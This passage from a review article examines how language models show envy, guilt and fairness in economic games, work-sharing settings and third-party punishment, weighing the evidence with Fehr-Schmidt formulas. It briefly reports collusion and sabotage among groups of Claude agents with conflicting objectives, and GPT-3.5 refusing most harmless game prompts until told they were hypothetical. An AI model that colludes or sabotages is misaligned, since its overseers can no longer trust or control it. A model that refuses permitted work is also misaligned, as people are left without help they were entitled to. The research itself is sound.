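Every model gave something up in each setting, but none was consistently the most generous. Opus gave capacity least often and money most often. Opus also showed the most regard on average across all seven settings, at 38 per cent, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the others. That average includes comforting and protecting other models, so it does not measure willingness to sacrifice.

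Guilt about being ahead could explain some of the giving, as could concern for the total amount of work done. But the Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain why the models gave capacity so much more readily than money. Take each finished batch or purchase as one unit of payoff. A model that gives 12,000 units of capacity goes from 6 finished batches to 4, and the other from 0 to 12. A model that gives the money goes from 6 purchases to 5, and the other from 0 to 8. The conditions for giving are

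capacity: 6β > 2 + 8α

money: 6β > 1 + 3α.

Any player with an α of zero or more who gives capacity should therefore also give money. The same holds when counting dollars and units of capacity instead of finished items, with β cut-offs of about 0.49 for money and 0.57 for capacity. Yet all five models gave money less often than capacity, and GPT-5.5's rate of giving fell from 95 per cent for capacity to 3 per cent for money.

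The instructions are a likely reason. In the capacity setting, the prompt told models to do "what the situation calls for". In the purchasing setting, it told them to complete their assigned task "end to end", and a note said that money they transferred would not be available for their own list. GPT-5.5 repeated at every turn that a transfer would stop it from completing its list.

Cassel and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by rewording Opus's role in the capacity setting. When they made Opus responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, it gave almost every time, but when they told it to make progress on its own service's backlog, it almost never gave.

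A model that gives money may also be serving the people who assigned the work. The two purchasing desks belong to the same department, which gets 13 of its 14 items if the model gives and 6 if it doesn't. One Opus model reasoned in terms of "departmental welfare" rather than the interests of its own desk. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that concern for the other model caused any of the choices.

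### How cost and distress changed Opus's choices

Cassel and colleagues had Opus monitor a conversation in which one model insulted another. Opus could either intervene or let the conversation continue. The prompt stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if Opus intervened, and the researchers varied that number.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Opus intervened |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
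| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

These figures cover three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Opus intervened at least 80 per cent of the time, however much attention this took from conversations elsewhere that might have needed it. Opus's sensitivity to this trade-off is real but partly reflects the choice of conversations. Opus also gave up nothing of its own by intervening.

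Another test did involve Opus's own work. Opus had about 12 minutes left and needed nearly all of them to finish a task when it saw a message from another agent working on a mathematical proof. Opus replied at most 1.3 per cent of the time when the agent described steady progress or moderate difficulty. It replied 95 per cent of the time when the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was frustrated, and 100 per cent of the time when the agent added that it was exhausted and demoralised.

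A fixed dislike of inequality would not predict such a sudden change, though Opus may have inferred from the later messages that its help was needed. Any reply, however short, also counts as help here. In a longer version, where the models worked on their own tasks and could read a shared forum, Opus and GPT-5.5 each offered practical help in only 3 per cent of sessions, compared with 29 per cent for Gemini and 12 per cent for Kimi. Grok never did, and mostly posted status messages and hardly engaged with the other agent.

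### Favouring the same model

Opus was more generous when the other model was also Opus. It gave capacity in 75 per cent of sessions with another Opus and 26 per cent of those with the other four models. For money, the figures were 45 and 21 per cent. In the queue, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Cassel and colleagues ran 320 more purchasing sessions to find out whether the other model's name or its behaviour mattered. The other model was either Opus or GPT-5.5, sometimes under the wrong name. Opus gave money to 55 per cent of the models labelled Opus and 21 per cent of those labelled GPT-5.5. The model's true identity made almost no difference, as Opus gave money to 37 per cent of the models that were really Opus and 39 per cent of those that were really GPT-5.5.

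This is a problem for any single estimate of α or β, because the payoffs were identical and only the other model's name changed. Opus may also have counted the payoffs differently. In one session it reasoned that "both parties are effectively me", which would leave no other player to be ahead of or behind. But in its visible explanations, Opus usually cited efficiency when it gave money to a model labelled Opus, and its own task when it kept the money from a model with another name.

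The other models did not share this preference consistently. Across all five models, they gave capacity to their own kind in 83 per cent of sessions and to others in 80 per cent. The figures for money were 13.5 and 11.5 per cent. Grok gave less to other Grok models, but those models also asked for help much less often. Gemini did favour its own kind on the forum, where it offered help in 60 per cent of sessions with another Gemini and 21 per cent of sessions with other models.

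*neuralFOMO* paired each model only with other models in the points game. If Opus's preference is common among the older models, some of the apparent rivalry might disappear when a model plays against a copy of itself.

### Why the two studies differ

The points game and the work settings test opposite sides of inequity aversion. A model that chooses B over A in the points game avoids being behind, so its choice depends on α as well as β. A model that holds all the capacity or money starts ahead, so keeping everything indicates low guilt, not envy. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.4 would choose B in the "constant gap" table but could still share with someone who has nothing, if sharing did not leave the player far behind.

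Even so, the cases differ in what the models had to give up. In the points game, option A gave the model its own highest payoff and gave the other model five more points than option B did, so a model that chose A gave up only its lead. The newer models gave up parts of their assigned work, which should have been harder.

The framing could account for this. In an evaluation with a competitor and repeated cues about who is leading, a model may reasonably conclude that its rank is what matters. Choosing B would then be an attempt to do the task well. The models that Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested played Harmony Games competitively until they were told that the difference in points did not matter. Ramamoorthy and colleagues did not tell their models this. The work settings had no scoreboard, and the prompts did not ask the models to compare themselves with anyone.

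Differences between generations of models may also matter. The models in *neuralFOMO* came out in 2024 and 2025, and none of them appears in the later study. However, GPT-5.5 alone ranged from 3 to 95 per cent between two work settings, so the setting alone could produce a contrast this large. Newer models are not always considerate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. According to Cassel and colleagues, the sabotage occurred when the agents had conflicting objectives.

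Running the five newer models on the three points tables would separate these explanations, especially if half the prompts were neutral, leaving out the evaluation and the cues about who was leading. If the newer models also chose B under the original prompt but A under the neutral one, the framing would be the main cause. If they chose A under both prompts while the older models chose B under both, the model generation would matter more.

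Neither study had people do the same tasks, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' choices. Existing estimates of α and β don't provide one either, because they lead to different predictions. Under the formula, a player takes B in the "constant gap" table if α − β is above 0.5. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages give a difference of 0.60 for games in which both players act, but −0.13 for choices by one person alone. The difference was about 0.44 for the Zurich students who were averse to being behind, so the formula predicts that even they would take A and let the other player get more.

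## Paying to punish unfairness to someone else

In most of the games so far, players chose between payoffs for themselves and one other player. In the third-party punishment game, a bystander sees one player divide money with another and can pay to punish the divider. The victim's envy can't explain the punishment, because only the bystander decides whether to punish.

Suppose Player 1 keeps 20 of 30 points and gives Player 2 the other 10. A bystander with 10 points can accept the split or pay 3 of them to cut Player 1's payoff to zero. Player 2 gets 10 either way. A bystander who cared only about their own points would accept the split.

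The bystander can still envy Player 1, who has 20 points to their 10. With three players, the Fehr-Schmidt formula averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. Accepting is worth 10 − 5α and punishing is worth 7 − 1.5α − 3.5β, so the bystander punishes if α − β is above about 0.86. People do make such comparisons when they are the victims. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) found that victims punished cheats only when the cheating left them with less than the cheat.

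A bystander may also dislike selfishness, or unequal splits of any kind. In *Observing others give & take*, people punished selfish dividers most. They also punished dividers more often for giving away more than half than for splitting equally. Reputation can also affect punishment. The model agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) punished 16 per cent less when their decisions were private.

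### Four models and a thousand personas

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers gave each model 1,017 persona prompts, one for each person in the main study. Each prompt listed that person's age, gender and scores for traits such as depression, emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. This produced 4,068 model agents, but they were all the same four models with different prompts. A follow-up with another 142 people brought the number of adults to 1,159. People made about 64,000 of the 796,100 decisions, and the models made the rest.

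In the main study, everyone played 60 rounds as the bystander, with new simulated players each time. The rounds covered every combination of six splits of 30 points (from 15:15 to 20:10) and ten punishment costs (from 0 to 9 of the bystander's 10 points). Punishing always cut Player 1's payoff to zero, so the bystander chose whether to punish but not how heavily.

The researchers also measured emotion, because anger often accompanies costly punishment in people. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* cites research in which anger predicted punishment better than perceived unfairness did. People and models rated how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) their feelings were, each from −100 to 100, once for the split and once for how they felt after choosing.

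### How often each group punished

Overall, people punished in 35 per cent of rounds, o3-mini in 68 per cent, R1 in 79, V3 in 82 and GPT-3.5 in 86. The table gives the percentages for each split and cost, calculated from the study's regressions.

| Group | All even splits | All uneven splits | 16:14, free | 16:14, cost 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40 | 39 | 9 | 84 | 32 |
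| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 92 | 70 | 89 | 99 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 82 | 99 | 35 | 100 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 98 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 93 | 98 | 85 | 99 | 90 |

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost rose. V3 punished nearly every uneven split, regardless of the cost or how unequal the split was. R1 adjusted only slightly more to these factors. When the split was 16:14, o3-mini responded to cost at least as strongly as people did, but it usually paid even 9 points to punish a 20:10 split.

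GPT-3.5's choices don't look like an attempt to enforce fairness. It punished even splits 42 per cent of the time when punishment was free and 57 per cent of the time when punishment cost 9 points.

Envy of Player 1 can't explain V3's choices. In a 16:14 round where punishing costs 9 points, accepting leaves the bystander with 10 points, 6 behind Player 1 and 4 behind Player 2. Punishing leaves them with 1 point, which is 1 ahead of Player 1 but 13 behind Player 2. No α and β of zero or more make punishing worthwhile, yet V3 punished 92 per cent of the time. A competitive preference doesn't explain this either, because the bystander gains 7 points on Player 1 but loses 9 to Player 2.

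A simpler explanation is that V3 followed a rule suggested by its instructions. The models' prompt said that an even split "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other splits "are not absolutely fair", and V3 made the same distinction. Wu and colleagues describe the human instructions as equivalent, but people still treated 16:14 very differently from 20:10. Human bystanders may also distinguish even splits from all others, though less sharply, since *Observing others give & take* found that small departures from an equal split caused especially large increases in negative feelings and punishment.

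### What "emotion over cost" means

Wu and colleagues concluded that models "prioritised emotion over cost". They trained a program to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the cost of punishing and the two emotion ratings given before the choice. They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each contributed to the predictions. The table shows the contributions as percentages, with the two emotion ratings added together.

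| Group | Unfairness | Cost | Emotion ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 28 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 9 | 27 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 21 | 63 |

For every model except GPT-3.5, the emotion ratings contributed more than twice as much as cost to predicting the model's choices. But what predicts a choice may not be what causes it. For example, unfairness seems from these figures to have little effect on o3-mini's choices, even though o3-mini almost never punished an even split. Its emotion ratings changed with the unfairness of the split, so they already contained much of the same information.

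The result for o3-mini also depends on the personas. Without them, cost contributed 44 per cent and the emotion ratings 41 per cent. The personas included scores for emotional reactivity, which may have led the model to write feelings and choices that suited the character. But the four models still punished in 75 to 85 per cent of rounds without personas, so the personas don't explain the high punishment rates.

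Both reasoning models gave more weight to emotion than V3 and GPT-3.5 did, but they also reduced punishment more as the cost rose. Wu and colleagues compare this to child development, in which children gradually move from all-or-nothing reactions to weighing costs. Four models are too few to establish such a trend. The closest comparison is between V3 and R1, which is built on V3, and these two differed modestly in their response to cost.

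The researchers also found that as punishment became more expensive, emotion mattered less to people's choices but more to the reasoning models'. At least part of this difference probably arose because o3-mini and R1 punished almost every uneven split when punishment was free, which left little variation in their choices for their emotion ratings to predict. Their choices varied more when punishment was expensive.

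### Whether a stated emotion drives the choice

Among uneven splits, more negative emotion ratings went with more punishment. The correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. A model could produce this pattern by reporting an emotion that fits the choice it is about to make.

People rated their reaction to the split before they saw the cost of punishing. The models saw the split and the cost in the same prompt, then gave all their ratings and their choice in a single line, so the cost could affect their ratings. A reaction to the split alone shouldn't depend on the cost, but V3 rated the same splits more negatively when punishment was more expensive. In people, the cost had almost no relationship with the ratings.

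The prompt also contained a sample answer with a valence of −33 before a decision to punish and 24 after it, so the models had an example of someone feeling bad, punishing and then feeling better. When R1 punished, its average valence rose from −51 to 17, while people's rose from −6 to 17.

The main evidence that emotion affects choices comes from the follow-up, in which Wu and colleagues removed the emotion ratings from the task. All four models punished less without them. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds of punishment for o3-mini and for the 76 people who played both with and without ratings. It multiplied the odds by about 5 for R1, 11 for V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

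This shows that asking about emotion changes what a model chooses. But the request also introduces the subject of feelings and makes the model write numbers before it chooses, and either could explain the change. To test the second explanation in people, the researchers had another 66 participants solve sums and mark the answers on the same kind of grid, and their punishment rate did not change significantly. The researchers did not run this control on the models. The request most affected GPT-3.5 and V3, which don't reason before answering, so having to write something first may have contributed to the effect.

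The human comparison is also less certain than it looks, because it treats 1,420 choices from only 142 people as independent. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* found that people in a Prisoner's Dilemma punished less when they could communicate their emotions, but not when they expressed them privately. Drawing attention to emotion therefore doesn't always increase punishment.

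The follow-up doesn't rule out that models merely learned the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although Wu and colleagues argue that it does. A model trained on stories in which angry people punish others could also punish more after writing down an angry rating.

A better test of whether the written emotion affects the decision would insert an emotion rating into the model's answer, such as −60 in some runs and +20 in others, and then let the model choose. Researchers would still have to examine or change the model's internal activations to find out whether the words correspond to an emotion-like state. Wu and colleagues suggest looking for such states with sparse autoencoders.

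### Costs that nobody pays

The models lost nothing real by punishing. Wu and colleagues suggest this may have made the models more rigid, but did not test it.

People also had very little at stake, since each point was worth 0.01 yuan and the highest cost was 0.09 yuan, or about one US cent. The models' prompt described the same amounts as dollars and promised to pay out the earnings. People nevertheless responded more to cost than V3 or R1 did, so the size of the stakes can't explain the difference. It may still matter that people actually lose money, even if only a cent. But o3-mini's choices at 16:14 show that a model can respond strongly to a cost it never pays.

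The researchers told GPT-3.5, but not the other models, that the task was hypothetical and had "no real consequences", because it refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts without that message. It was the only model that tended to punish more as the cost rose. Running all four models with and without the message would show how much it affects their choices.

### Newer models and other kinds of punishment

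Not all newer models punish at these high rates. The August 2026 version of *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares ten models with the same 1,017 people in the same game. Gemini 3 Pro punished in 13 per cent of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and GPT-5 in 33, compared with 35 per cent for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro punished in 36 to 49 per cent of rounds, and the four models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 58 to 83 per cent.

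Lei and colleagues attribute the newest models' restraint to better reasoning. Models with higher scores on a test of difficult academic questions tended to punish less, but with only ten models, the rank correlation of −0.56 could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores on the test, but their punishment rates were only 9 and 1 percentage points above the human rate. The developer may matter as much as reasoning ability, since the four models that punished most all came from two companies.

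GPT-5's average punishment rate is close to people's, but the paper does not report whether it responded to unfairness and cost as people did. Its emotion ratings varied less than those of any other model, so a model can punish at a human-like rate without giving human-like emotion ratings. Lei and colleagues did not test whether the ratings influenced the choices. The claim that models put emotion before cost therefore still rests on the four older models in *Outraged AI*, which does not seem to have been published in a journal.

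Models also do not always punish the player who behaved unfairly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested them in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot and can then pay to punish one another. Most of the models punished high contributors more than low contributors, which penalises generosity. A model with 32 billion parameters was an exception and mainly punished low contributors.

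## What likeness to human players can and cannot show

GPT-5 punished unfair dividers about as often as people did, and Llama's cooperation rates resembled those of the Barcelona visitors. Both results compare one model's average with the average of hundreds of people. They don't show whether the model chose for the same reasons as people or would choose the same way in another game. Whether a match is desirable depends on what the model is for.

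### One player or a population

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, repeated Horton's earlier dictator-game study with newer models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each made six of Charness and Rabin's two-option choices 100 times. Without a persona prompt, Llama tended to choose the larger payoff for itself, while the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff. Each model chose fairly consistently, whereas people were often split between the two options.

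The researchers then gave each model three personas, one that cared only about fairness, one only about the total payoff and one only about its own payoff. The models nearly always followed these personas. The table shows the mix of personas whose combined choices came closest to the human percentages.

| Model | Own payoff | Total payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | 49% | 0% |
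| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 37% | 10% |

The zeros are weak evidence that people don't mind inequality, because the estimated share of inequity-averse people depends on how a selfish persona breaks a tie. In one of the six choices, the decider gets 400 either way, so a persona that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to prefer either option. If every persona otherwise follows its instructions perfectly, the best mix includes about 10 per cent fairness personas when the selfish persona always gives the other player the larger amount, and none when it picks at random.

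The mixes also made better predictions in two-stage games, where one player can take a fixed division or leave the choice to the other. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them. The typical error therefore fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large.

All the variety in these samples came from the personas. A model without a persona acted like a single player, so the researchers had to supply the other players' preferences and work out how common each should be.

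A single AI player can pass for human in some tests. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly students, in six games. They repeatedly drew one of a model's choices and one person's choice at random, and the choice that was more common among people won. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly drawn person did.

A player that always makes the same choice can do very well on this test. Suppose 50 per cent of people offer half, 30 per cent offer nothing and 20 per cent offer a third. A model that always offers half ties half the time and wins the rest, although it reproduces only one of the three behaviours. Mei and colleagues point this out themselves, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) repeats the warning.

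Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, ran the same test on five families of models and also measured the distance between whole distributions of choices, with 0 meaning identical. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate, at 46.4 per cent, but its distribution was further from people's (22.3) than those of Mistral Large 2 (20.5) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20.7). Llama and Mistral were only 4.5 apart. Of all the versions tested, an old GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution, probably because its answers varied more.

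Running a model many times doesn't produce a sample of people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. They asked how likely it was that this person was the doctor. When the model had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it answered 100 per cent in all 210 trials. When it made those estimates last, its median answer was 95 per cent. The 210 trials show how one model answers one prompt, but not how 210 people would differ. This was a probability task, but the same limit applies to economic games.

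Pooling different models doesn't solve this. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf had twelve open-weight models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with little variation within most models. The average was about 78 per cent, well above the human range. Seven of the twelve came from Alibaba's Qwen series, so there is no reason to expect the differences between the models to mirror those between people.

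### Different causes of the same choices

A model whose choices match people's may be repeating accounts of the experiment from its training data. It may have learned in training to give answers that people approve of, or it may be following cues in the prompt. Or its choices may depend on the payoffs in the way that α and β describe. These four causes can produce identical choices in a well-known game with the usual payoffs, but they should produce different choices when researchers change the game.

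| Cause | Same payoffs, new story | Familiar story, new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of published results | the match fades if the model no longer recognises the game | the old human pattern persists |
| Trained social desirability | the match lasts while the approved answer is obvious | the model stays generous even at a higher cost |
| Following the prompt | choices follow the new wording | choices follow the wording, whatever the payoffs |
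| Weighing payoffs | choices stay the same | choices shift as far as α and β predict |

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that recall could explain apparently emergent behaviour. "Data leakage" means that a model's training text included the material researchers are testing it on. They were responding to an experiment in which pairs of models earned points for picking the same name, and whole groups settled on one name. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. The same result could therefore come from models developing a convention or reproducing one described in their training text.

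But recognising a game when asked about it doesn't prove that recognition determines a model's choices. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiment, accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that leakage is a concern, but argue that groups of models can still organise themselves in ways that differ from model to model. Bin Tareaf tested another possible shortcut by giving each model the list of names in a different order. Seven of eight models still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, so part of their speed had come from seeing the names in the same order.

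Barrie and Törnberg suggest that a completely new game would be a better test than a known one disguised with odd symbols, since the disguise probably won't hide the game's structure. They also note that what people have read can affect how they play. Economics students, for example, reach equilibrium more often than others in coordination games.

Recall doesn't automatically produce human-like choices either. Charness and Rabin's paper was almost certainly in the training data of Horton and colleagues' four models, yet without personas the models' choices differed a lot from the published results. GPT-4 can also predict people's answers without recalling them. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that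 it could not have read. The model was predicting other people's answers, so these results show that it can generalise about people, but not what determines its own choices in games.

Changing the payoffs gives more direct evidence. Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused got 40 of the 100 points instead of none. A selfish responder should then refuse anything below 40. He offered each model fixed amounts from 10 to 50, so that its threshold didn't depend on what a proposer offered. Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained for reasoning, had the threshold expected of a selfish responder. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, though refusing would have given it 40.

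Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised threshold. The model had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. This cutoff is close to a third of the pot, the level below which people often refuse, and the model gave up a few points each time.

Guilt could explain the same choices. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, refusing puts the responder 40 points ahead. By the Fehr-Schmidt formula, refusing is then worth 40 − 40β, and accepting an offer of s is worth s − α(100 − 2s). The responder accepts when

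s ≥ (40 − 40β + 100α)/(1 + 2α).

A player with α = 0 and β = 0.2 accepts everything in the ordinary game, but when refusing pays, its threshold is 32, so it refuses 30 and accepts 33. Qwen3-14B moved its threshold from 25 to 33, exactly as a player with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 would. A threshold below 40 therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the payoffs. Two thresholds are too few to show that these models have such preferences, since some pair of α and β values will fit almost any upward shift. Two other models lowered their thresholds when refusing began to pay, which no α of zero or more and β below 1 can explain.

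Paying the proposer 40 after a refusal as well would help distinguish guilt from recall. Refusing would no longer create a gap between the players' payoffs, so a player without envy should raise its threshold to 40, whatever its β. A model repeating a memorised human threshold would stay near a third.

There is also evidence for the other two causes. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more as a dictator when told that a game host was watching, which would fit trained social desirability, though people may do the same. When they asked GPT-4 to play as a mathematician, it usually accepted 1 dollar out of 100, but as a legislator it usually demanded 50. The payoffs were the same, so the prompt must have changed the choice. Wu and colleagues' prompt described uneven splits as not absolutely fair, which may also be why DeepSeek-V3 punished them almost automatically.

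Researchers can also compare the rules that best predict human and model choices. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 simple computer opponents. Four language models played under similar conditions. A system called AlphaEvolve then wrote short programs to predict each player's next move, keeping those that predicted well and were easy to read.

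Models and people can produce similar overall results while following different rules. The programs that best described how people and Gemini 2.5 Pro played had the same two parts, one that learned which moves worked and one that tracked the opponent. But Gemini's program tracked the opponent in more detail and took into account how the moves not chosen would have done. The strongest models won more often than people, although their win rates followed similar trends.

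Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues warn that a program that predicts choices may not describe what caused them. Rock-paper-scissors can't reveal envy, because winning a round always improves both a player's own score and their lead. The same method might be more informative with the Barcelona games, where it could show whether the programs that predict people's and models' choices compare the two players' payoffs.

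### Choices without stakes

Mei and colleagues couldn't pay the chatbots, so they asked how the models would behave in each role. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, objects that simulated survey respondents also have no real stake in the issues they are asked about.

Researchers can test whether a model predicts what paid people will do without giving the model any stakes, because they can check its predictions against those people's choices. Missing stakes matter more for claims about the model's own preferences, because its answers might change if the points were useful to it.

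Researchers could test this by letting a model exchange points for something it needs for the rest of its task, such as the computing capacity in Cassel and colleagues' work settings. If the model's refusal threshold stayed the same, the α from hypothetical games would at least predict choices that have consequences. The result still wouldn't show that the model experiences losing the capacity as a loss.

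### Tests for calling a profile a trait

A decision profile is more like a trait if it stays much the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as new wording, another game, a different role or a later version of the model. Requiring perfect stability would be too strict, since people don't show it either.

It is fair to require that a model's answers vary less across neutral descriptions of a game than they differ from other models' answers. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games without changing the payoffs. They used a model's choices under some descriptions to fit a formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs. They then tested that formula on a new description and compared it with a formula fitted directly to the new description. A score of 0 means the two formulas worked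 equally well, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

The average score, where higher means less stable, was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, about 0.20 for two-choice games, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. The games researchers use most to measure envy and guilt were therefore among the least stable. Asking the models to reason step by step improved stability overall but made it about a fifth worse in the ultimatum game.

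These scores are worst cases, and they don't show how many dollars the offers moved. Dong and colleagues also found that knowing the description as well as the payoffs explained about 8 percentage points more of the variation in choices when models answered directly, and 3 when they reasoned first. These averages include the stable games, but they suggest that wording usually matters less than a score of 0.5 implies. The study had no human participants and no models from 2026.

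Bin Tareaf similarly found that presenting the same information differently usually had little effect. It significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content did so in 56 of 111. A few changes in presentation had large effects, though. For example, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

The second test is whether α and β estimated from one game predict choices in another. The human standard for comparison is low, since a high β (strong guilt) did little to predict who offered half in Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game. Xie and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money equally as a dictator but offered 90 dollars or more out of 100 in the ultimatum game. A β above 0.5 would explain the equal splits, but no α of zero or more would explain the ultimatum offers.

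A model can have a trait and still choose differently in different games. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly chose as if they valued both players' payoffs equally, but that pure selfishness best fitted their choices in the ultimatum game. Even a selfish player can do well by offering an even split when people refuse low offers.

The role a model has just played shouldn't matter much. But GPT-4 demanded less as a responder after playing as the proposer, and GPT-3.5 offered more as a proposer after playing as the responder. Playing another role also changes people's choices, so a fair test would compare the size of the shift in models and in people. Changing from player to adviser is different, because the money then belongs to someone else.

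Testing across versions has no close human equivalent. The Zurich students kept their types for three months, but retesting a model after three months mainly measures noise if its weights haven't changed. A model changes when its developer releases an update. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices were more concentrated in a later version and closer to accepting any offer. In Lei and colleagues' third-party game, Gemini 3 Pro punished far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A profile therefore describes a particular version, and a claim that "Gemini" or "GPT" is envious is too broad to test.

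None of these studies ran all four tests on the same model. From the existing results, we can call some narrow patterns stable, such as Claude 3 Haiku's even splits across Einwiller and colleagues' dictator prompts, but not a model's general level of envy or guilt.

### Simulating people

Some uses of AI models require human-like envy. Suppose an employer wants to predict how staff will react if only some of them get a raise. Simulated staff who care only about their own pay would not object to a colleague's raise, so the forecast would miss the real employees who would. The simulation should also include the right number of employees who would object, because the average employee may not react at all.

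The main argument for simulating people is that it makes early testing cheap. Horton and colleagues recommend using simulations to explore ideas and plan experiments, then confirming the results with people. In a commentary on the 2026 *Nature* version of the survey study, Bickley writes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, even though it ranked them well. If explaining the pay policy really reduced refusals by 5 percentage points, such a model might predict a reduction of 10. The employer could still use the model to choose the best of several explanations, but not to judge whether that explanation was worth the cost. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing people with simulated respondents sometimes works but is unreliable.

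Persona prompts can add some of the missing envy, but a prompt that names a trait may exaggerate it. Researchers should therefore fit the mix of personas to people's choices in one set of games and test it on other games, as Horton and colleagues did. They should also check how each simulated person's choices relate to one another.

### Negotiating for someone

A model's envy can cost a client money when it negotiates for them. In an ultimatum game, a model with α = 0.5 would refuse an offer of 20 out of 100, and the client would get nothing. A client who wants as much money as possible would prefer a model with no envy, which would accept the 20.

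Too much concern for the other side is just as harmful. Mei and colleagues' best-fitting formula for GPT-4 gives equal weight to both players' payoffs. A negotiator that followed this formula would have no reason to prefer a high price for its client over a low one, because the price only moves money between the two sides. Mei and colleagues suggest that such generosity could make models suitable for negotiation and dispute resolution, and a University of Michigan article by Jared Wadley repeats this. That makes sense for a mediator, but someone representing one side owes more to that side.

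The best argument for human-like refusals is that they can improve the offers a negotiator receives. If the other side knows that a negotiator accepts anything, it has little reason to offer more than the minimum. GPT-5 mini, which accepted almost any offer in Araujo and Uhlig's study, also offered other AIs very little. If a reputation for refusing low offers raises the usual offer from 10 to 30, the negotiator's client still gains on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of the deals fail.

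This benefit doesn't require an envious model. The client can set a minimum, tell the other side about it, and lower it when a bad deal is better than none. Some clients would rather walk away than accept an insulting offer, and a model acting for them should follow their α, not its own. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), earlier studies found that models refuse low offers unless told to maximise their payoff. Most of the models in the ultimatum studies above accepted low offers without that instruction, so the client can't rely on a model either to refuse or to accept them by default.

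A negotiator needs to predict envy in the people it deals with. Otherwise it may offer them too little, as GPT-5 mini did by Araujo and Uhlig's measure.

Results from mixed games don't show that playing like a person is generally better or worse. In *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark that compares people and models in several kinds of economic games, people earned less for themselves in negotiation than any of the models. In bargaining, they did better than the models in one role and considerably worse in the other.

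### Dividing things among other people

A model that allocates hospital appointments or a charity's budget receives nothing itself, so there is no payoff of its own to compare with anyone else's. Applying the three-player Fehr-Schmidt formula anyway gives an absurd result. If the model gets nothing and the recipients get a and b, the outcome is worth

−(α/2)(a + b).

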